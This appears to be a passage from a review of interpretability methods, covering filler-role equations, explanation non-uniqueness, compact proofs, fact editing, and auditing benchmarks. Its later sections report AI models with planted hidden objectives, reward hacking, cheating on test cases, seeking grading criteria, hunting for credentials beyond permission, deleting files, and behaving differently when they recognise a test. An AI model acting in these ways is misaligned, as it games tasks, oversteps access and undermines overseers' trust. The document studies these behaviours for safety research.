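Surprisingly, the newly trained network often reconstructed sentences better from the equation's activations than from the real ones. For complex sentences and the middle layer of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b, it reconstructed 71% of sentences exactly from the real activations and 96% from the equation's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's activations are a noisy version of a symbolic structure that the equation reproduces cleanly. But the equation starts from the sentence itself, so it can supply words that the real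 activations had partly lost. The result is also weak evidence about whether the language model uses this structure, because the new network did the reconstructing.

The main experiment tested GPT-OSS-20b's own answers on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three kinds of sentence rewriting (active to passive, past to present tense, and statement to question). McCoy and colleagues trained an equation for each of the model's 25 layers. While the model read a question, they replaced its activations at every layer and token with those computed by that layer's equation. They kept the original activations only for the instructions and examples, since these were the same for every question. The model then had to write its answer from the replacements.

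The best roles described positions specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object". Equations that gave each token only its own filler and role did worse, so the model seems to gather information about earlier words at each token. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the activations for "poet" also had to represent "spy", with a role that combined the positions of both words.

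With these roles, GPT-OSS-20b was nearly as accurate as before on all six tasks. The largest average loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. This is strong evidence that the equation preserves most of what the model needs for these tasks. However, the score measures accuracy, not agreement with the model's original answers. The model normally gets only 76% of the syllogisms right, and it could keep that score while making different mistakes.

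The equation is also less compact than it looks. The tasks used up to 3,771 roles, and W alone has millions of trained numbers in each layer. People can read only the list of fillers and roles, and the rest is as opaque as the network's own weights. Analyzing this one model took over 3,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

### Editing one word or position

A good replacement for a whole set of activations might still misrepresent its parts, so McCoy and colleagues also made small edits to the network's real activations. To change Z to U in the third position of a list, they subtracted the equation's vector for "Z in third position" and added its vector for "U in third position". If the activations are sums of such vectors, the decoder should behave as though the network had been given the new list.

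This resembles steering by adding directions, but the equation determines both the direction and the strength, so the researcher doesn't have to search for a setting that works. The edits worked almost every time in the list-processing networks that use a single encoding. McCoy and colleagues also tried 31 kinds of edit in GPT-OSS-20b, with 100 examples of each, and the answers changed as intended 90.3% of the time. The table shows some of these edits.

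| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number in a sum | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Change how many times a program repeats a list | 100% |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

Changing 3 to 8 in the sum −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. To make such an edit, the researchers changed the activations of the token itself and of every later token that should contain information about it. Changing only the token itself worked almost as well for replacing a word or number, but much less well for moving one, so information about position appears to be spread across more tokens.

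McCoy and colleagues tested whether edits that move an adjective work only because they change its place in the word order. They used pairs of edits that move a word between the same two positions but change the grammar differently. Moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from the fifth word to the eighth in both "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". But the adjective moves to the object in the first sentence and away from the object in the second.

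If only word order mattered, the vector for one edit would work on the other sentence. Across eight comparisons, the edits succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on their intended sentences and 0% to 61% of the time on mismatched ones. The higher mismatched rates came from sentences with relative clauses, where word order may explain part of the effect. For prepositional phrases, the mismatched edits almost never worked.

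### Pairings left out of training

The equation can reproduce a network's activations even if the network has no general way to combine fillers and roles. The network might store "cats as subject" and "dogs as subject" as two unrelated vectors. Given enough dimensions, the equation can learn a separate vector for every such pair.

To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues left some pairings out of the equation's training data. For example, the data might include A in other positions and other letters in first position, but never A in first position. The network itself had been trained on these pairings. If it stored them as unrelated vectors, the equation could not infer the missing ones from the rest. At best, it would place the letters from familiar pairings correctly and order the others at random. Three letters can be ordered in six ways, so with three unfamiliar pairings it would be right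 one time in six.

They tested this reasoning on two networks they had built. One combined fillers and roles systematically, and the other had a random vector for each pair. The equation reproduced both networks when it was fitted to all the pairings, but only the systematic one when some were left out. A high score on the pairings used for fitting therefore cannot show that a network combines fillers and roles systematically.

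McCoy and colleagues also added a penalty that made the equation's filler and role vectors use fewer dimensions. For full-stop activations in three models, the penalty raised accuracy with five unseen pairings from 0% to between 86% and 90%. Without the penalty, the equation did well on all of GPT-OSS-20b's six tasks except arithmetic. The next table gives the results for GPT-OSS-20b with two unseen pairings, where the guessing strategy would be right half the time.

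| Task | Without the penalty | With the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Syllogisms | 79% | 94% |
| Python programs | 93% | 100% |
| Active to passive | 100% | 100% |
| Past to present tense | 100% | 100% |
| Statement to question | 100% | 100% |

These figures come from the examples used to choose the penalty strength. On separate examples with several unseen pairings, the equation again did much better than guessing on every task except arithmetic. So the arithmetic substitution shows that the equation can reproduce the needed activations, but it doesn't show that GPT-OSS-20b combines numbers with positions in a general way.

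A successful substitution test doesn't show that the network can handle combinations absent from its training data. McCoy and colleagues note that networks often fail on such combinations, and suggest that a network may learn systematic vectors only for the combinations it was trained on.

### What the equation leaves unexplained

The experimenter supplies the roles. For arithmetic or a fixed type of sentence, people know enough about the task to guess sensible roles, and a simple program could do the whole task perfectly. It's much less clear which roles to propose for a conversation or a news article. In earlier work on small networks, some of the same researchers let the method find its own roles. They chose not to do that here so they could focus on how activations represent a known structure.

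A richer account can also reproduce the results of a simpler one. If a network records only positions counted from the start, an equation with two-ended positions can reproduce it by ignoring the distance from the end. A successful substitution therefore shows that the account contains enough information, not that the network represents everything in it. To find out how much of the account the network represents, a researcher would have to simplify the account until it failed. McCoy and colleagues didn't do this, because they wanted to know whether some account of this form works, not which one is correct. The test also can't distinguish between several other schemes for combining fillers and roles, because they are special cases of the same equation.

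The equation also doesn't explain how the network produces its activations. McCoy and colleagues don't think the network actually computes tensor products, and they compare their work to describing the structure of a feather without explaining how feathers grow. The equation doesn't explain the later steps either. In the arithmetic task, it describes how the model stores the numbers but not how the model multiplies them.

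The structure may be missing from the parts of a model that are easiest to put into words. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) found that probes could read who did what to whom from three models' full activations, but did little better than chance on the small part of those activations that a recent method translates into words. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), a companion to McCoy and colleagues' work, uses filler-role structure to explain why several existing interpretability methods succeed.

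### Many explanations for one network

Even the exclusive-or network has two accounts that pass the substitution test, so the test can't be used to choose between them. In one, the output is the number of inputs that are on minus twice "both on". In the other, it is "either input is on" minus "both on".

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits in it, meaning parts of the network that still give every answer correctly when everything else is removed. For each circuit, there were on average 536 ways to label its neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

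They also worked in the other direction, starting with two programs for exclusive-or and looking for neurons that could hold each program's intermediate values. They scored each match with interchange interventions. Both programs got perfect scores, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

Slightly larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with programs. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but didn't bring it down to one. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

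The counts are so high partly because the criteria are loose. The circuit search tests only whether the remaining neurons give the right answers on their own, not whether the full network relies on them or whether the omitted neurons do anything. Many of the alternatives also place the same logic in different neurons. These are still different claims about where to intervene, but they don't all describe different methods.

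Choosing the simplest explanation helps only to a point. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and they question why an entirely different explanation should be rejected merely for using one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify any omissions. Someone who wants only prediction and control can reasonably accept several explanations, as long as they agree about the effects of the changes that person plans to make. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same motions. If the explanations predict different results for an edit, making the edit can help to choose between them.

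### When any algorithm fits any network

Early interchange interventions swapped whole neurons. A later method, distributed alignment search, transforms the activations so that each of the program's values has its own coordinates. It trains this mapping until swapping those coordinates makes the network produce the answers that the program predicts. Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, such as rotations.

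Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit on the mapping, and under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. Passing the test is then no evidence for one algorithm over another. The main assumptions are that different inputs always give a layer different activations, and that every possible output can be produced by some activations at that layer. Because the activations then determine the input exactly, a flexible enough mapping can work like a lookup table. It can identify the two inputs in a swap, look up the algorithm's answer and set activations that make the network give it. The objection that internal coordinates are arbitrary relied on the same freedom to relabel activations.

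This also happens with mappings that researchers can train in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm had one intermediate value, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm perfectly fitted language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. When the mapping was linear, the fit improved during training roughly as the model's performance did.

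Linear mappings are therefore a useful restriction, but using them assumes that networks store information linearly. Some networks appear to store certain concepts non-linearly, and a linear test would miss those concepts. Even a linear mapping sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that the mapping had learned part of the task. Another option is to compare accuracy with the mapping's complexity, but nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity is too much.

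Testing on new material also helps. The flexible mapping failed when Sutter and colleagues trained it on one set of names and tested it on another. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. The choice of new material matters, though, because the mappings did work on new sentences with familiar names.

McCoy and colleagues meet several of these restrictions. Their equation has a fixed form in which each filler and role contributes separately to the total, so it can't transform activations to fit an arbitrary algorithm. They trained it to match the network's activations rather than to produce the right answers, so it had no direct way to learn the task itself, as a flexible mapping can. And because it replaced all the activations for a question, it could not succeed by describing a small part of them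 and relying on the network for the rest.

The unseen pairings test the equation on new material, and it passed on every GPT-OSS-20b task except arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues control less well for complexity. In five of the six tasks, the winning scheme had more roles than the strongest general-purpose alternative, for example 3,771 versus 1,329 for Python programs. But it had fewer in syllogisms, so the number of roles alone does not explain the results. The equation's success is therefore not trivial in Sutter and colleagues' sense.

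The experiments don't establish a single explanation, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that they do. For list reversal, positions counted from the end worked almost as well as positions counted from both ends. The experiments provide much stronger evidence for the general claim that these networks pair elements with positions than for any particular list of roles.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

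A substitution test covers only the inputs that someone tries, whereas a compact proof uses an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy over all of them. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, a researcher turns an explanation E into a program V(θ, E), where θ stands for the network's weights. The program calculates this minimum. An explanation scores well if the guaranteed accuracy is close to the real accuracy and the proof takes little computation.

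*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tries this on very small language models trained to output the largest number in a list. If each list has four numbers from 0 to 63, running the model on all of the roughly 16.8 million lists would establish its exact accuracy without any explanation. If the explanation is that the model attends mainly to the largest number and copies it, the proof can instead check how much more the model attends to the larger number in each of the 4,096 ordered pairs, and how well it copies each number. Together, these results can give a guarantee about every list without running them all.

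A false explanation leads to a weak guarantee, not a false one, because the program checks everything against the weights. If the model often attended to the first number instead of the largest, the program could guarantee only a low accuracy. The researchers found that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees, so the guarantee can serve as a score for the explanation. It can also help in choosing between explanations that pass the same substitution test, since one may support a shorter or tighter proof. If one explanation gives a shorter proof and another a tighter guarantee, the comparison may not settle which is better.

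The main obstacle is small errors with no known pattern. An explanation always leaves out some of the network's calculations, and a proof has to allow for the largest effect they could have. If ten omitted terms could each lower the score of the right answer by 0.1, the proof must allow for a drop of 1, although the terms might mostly cancel out. These errors build up with each step. The experiments used models with a single layer and none of the ordinary neurons that make up much of a large language model, and even there the researchers could not shorten one part of the proof by much. They suggest accepting guarantees about typical cases instead of the worst case, which might work on larger models but would not be certain to hold for rare inputs.

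## Evidence from editing, auditing and released models

Researchers can also test a description by using it for a task that would need doing anyway, such as correcting a model's factual errors or finding a hidden fault, and comparing the result with what people achieve without the description.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a language model stores a fact helps in choosing which weights to change if the fact is false or outdated. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, could already complete correctly.

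They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of patching:

1. Run the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations at one word in a few neighbouring layers, and see how far the probability recovers.

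The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

(p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, for example, the effect would be 0.5. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues then edited the facts with ROME, a 2022 method that changes one weight matrix in one layer to make the model give a new answer, here a false one. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. If location mattered, edits at a given layer should have worked best on the facts that tracing located there. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding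 the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures are less striking than they look because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with a second model, a second dataset, another way of locating facts and other measures of success, such as whether an edit carried over to paraphrases.

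They also tried tasks that resembled tracing more closely, including erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the right answer despite the noise. Across four editing methods, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. The link was strongest when the model had to overcome the noise, a task of little practical use.

They suggest this happens because an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add. Similarly, only h2 detects "both on" in the exclusive-or network, but we can cancel its effect by editing h1. If h1 becomes max(0, 2x1 + 2x2 − 1), its activations at the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 3, and the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The network now computes "at least one input is on", although h2 is unchanged.

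Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model carries a fact, but not where to intervene to change it. A successful edit is also little evidence that the fact was at the edited location, because ROME succeeds at layer 6 even on facts that tracing places elsewhere. Many researchers had used such edits to support claims about where a fact is located.

Tracing did help at a coarser level by drawing attention to the activations at the last word of the subject. ROME works better on average when it targets that word. The experiments covered only short English statements of fact and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the results may not extend to other kinds of knowledge or to larger models.

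### Looking for planted faults

In an auditing game, people try to discover a goal or fault planted in a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Anthropic ran in 2025, using a model with a hidden objective involving reward hacking (getting high scores without doing what the task intended). Three of four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and nobody can play again after learning the answer.

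Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them repeat the game many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

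The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Three of the tools prompt the model in unusual ways. Prefilling forces it to begin its answer with chosen words, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue plain text outside a chat. In the "scaffolded" versions of these tools, another language model writes many varied inputs. Five other tools use the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an "activation oracle" that describes activations in words, and two kinds of steering.

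| Extra tool | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The internal tools helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate hardly changed. After the stronger training against confession, the internal tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points.

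Steering towards honesty did harm because steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports. Such steering changes a model's output without necessarily making it more truthful.

A sparse autoencoder helped the agent find one model's bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It did better with the activation oracle, succeeding in 14 runs, and with scaffolded prefilling and text completion, succeeding in 15 runs with each. This model was one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, so these results may overstate how well all of the tools work.

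A relevant description can still fail to help if the user doesn't turn it into the right hypothesis. In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating.

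The comparison also depends on how much work went into each tool. Without scaffolding, the three prompting tools were no better than chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it. The internal tools had filters to remove noise, but the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle used activations from only 50 generic prompts. Those activations may contain little trace of a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. These tools might do better with prompts chosen to suit each hypothesis.

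Other studies that Sheshadri and colleagues cite are more favourable to internal tools. In a 2025 auditing game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. In another 2025 study, an agent that compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. But this method requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and such narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops during ordinary training.

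The last problem applies to any test with planted faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary with how researchers trained the model, and that a tool's advantage may not carry over to naturally occurring behaviour. It measures a tool by how much better an agent predicts with it than without it.

### When further training changes a feature's effect

After a language model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers use post-training to turn it into a chatbot or agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model made available only to selected partners, reports an attempt to explain what post-training had changed. The researchers took records of the model working as an agent, cut each one off just before a misaligned action, and had the versions from before and after post-training continue from there. After post-training, cheating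 on tasks and taking actions beyond what the user wanted increased most, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common.

The researchers then looked for internal features that could explain these changes. They found that the causal effects of individual features had often changed during post-training, so they could not explain a change in behaviour just by showing that a feature had become more or less active. They also found no clear relationship between a feature's effect under steering and how much its activation had shifted.

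In the exclusive-or network, monitoring only when h2 is active can miss a change in its effect on the output. Suppose further training changes h2's output weight from −2 to −1. The unit is still active only when both inputs are on, so the label "both on" passes every test of when it is active. But removing h2 at (1,1) now raises the output by 1 instead of 2, and the network computes "at least one input is on" instead of exclusive-or.

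More generally, a feature's contribution is its activation f times the rate g at which the output changes with it. Between two checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different points in training, the contribution changes by

g Δf + f Δg + Δf Δg.

Comparing activations reveals only Δf. A label that describes a feature's effect at one checkpoint needs retesting at the next, even if the feature still responds to the same inputs.

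Anthropic gives no figure for how many features changed or by how much. Part of the change may also come from the sparse autoencoder, because the researchers trained it on a single snapshot of the model and it may describe other snapshots less accurately. In some cases, the researchers could not find the cause of an unwanted behaviour from the features but found it with a simpler method. They searched the training data for key phrases or commands from the behaviour and found examples that had reinforced it.

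### Steering a model's riskier behaviour

Mythos Preview's system card also reports steering experiments on early versions of the model. In one episode, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the result with a digital signature, but the model lacked the necessary credentials. It searched files for them and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory.

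Strongly amplifying the feature greatly reduced the search for credentials, because the model declared the task unsafe and refused. From the label, one would expect amplification to make such behaviour more common. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but the model then carried on with the task by ordinary means. In some other episodes, moderate amplification increased the misbehaviour and stronger amplification reduced it.

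Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the forbidden action and a negative judgement of it. If so, weak amplification makes the action more salient, and strong amplification triggers refusal. A researcher who only suppressed the feature might have concluded that it promotes the behaviour, and one who only amplified it strongly might have concluded the opposite.

Emotion directions also predicted and changed destructive behaviour. The researchers collected real coding sessions in which the model had taken destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, and reran the last step. Surprisingly, steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering towards frustration or paranoia did the reverse. Without steering, positive emotion directions were more active just before destructive actions than before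 harmless pauses for thought.

Other experiments concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic had already made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more by subtracting a direction for being tested. In Mythos Preview, it suppressed three directions, for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. This moderately increased misaligned behaviour, but the model still misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

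The increase was largest for helping users with misuse. Deception rose only slightly, with no transcript scoring above 4 out of 10 for it, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. This is some evidence against the worry that the model was hiding serious deception during tests. One possible explanation for the rise in misuse is that the model had been behaving better because it recognised a test. Another is that the same directions help it detect suspicious requests. Random directions had smaller effects or none that were statistically significant, so the rise was probably not just a result of disturbing the model, but this comparison doesn't show which explanation is correct.

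Evaluation awareness is difficult to measure. Anthropic used a probe and a tool that puts activations into words, and the two agreed only weakly. The second tool passed a basic check, since signs of awareness, spoken or unspoken, appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns during audits but in only about 0.3% of turns in ordinary coding sessions at the company.

Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness. A score that high is supposed to mean that awareness shaped a concrete choice. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. The score is a language model's judgement of internal evidence, so even a high score doesn't establish whether the audited model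 would have chosen differently without the awareness. An experiment that suppresses the awareness can address that question directly.

Features can help find problems even when the features' effects are unknown. Anthropic searched transcripts from Mythos Preview's training for unusually high activity in features related to deception, cheating and other concerns. Another language model then had to discard cases in which Mythos Preview was only reading about such a concept or writing fiction. One remaining transcript stood out because a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while Mythos Preview looked for files containing the grading criteria. In the three examples Anthropic describes, the questionable actions were also visible in the transcripts, so a monitor that read only the text might have caught them.

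### Usefulness depends on the alternatives

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it too had moved away from trying to understand networks completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. Its practical goals are to detect misalignment that a model does not put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

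One reason for the change is that a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A second reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators may not be able to tell why from the transcript.

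These are reasons to want better internal tools, but they don't show that the present ones are good enough. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods can handle the failures that behavioural tests miss. Auditing benchmarks could help settle this, but their results depend on what the internal tools are compared with. In the search for the bias against AI regulation, the sparse autoencoder did much better than chat alone but much worse than scaffolded prefilling. The agent never had both tools at once, so the benchmark can't show whether the autoencoder would have found anything that prefilling missed.

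A more skilled auditor could benefit more or less from internal tools. It might understand what the feature for programming formats implied, or it might think of better questions and not need the feature. If models put less of their reasoning into words, an internal tool that now does worse than reading transcripts could become the better choice, even if its descriptions were no more accurate.
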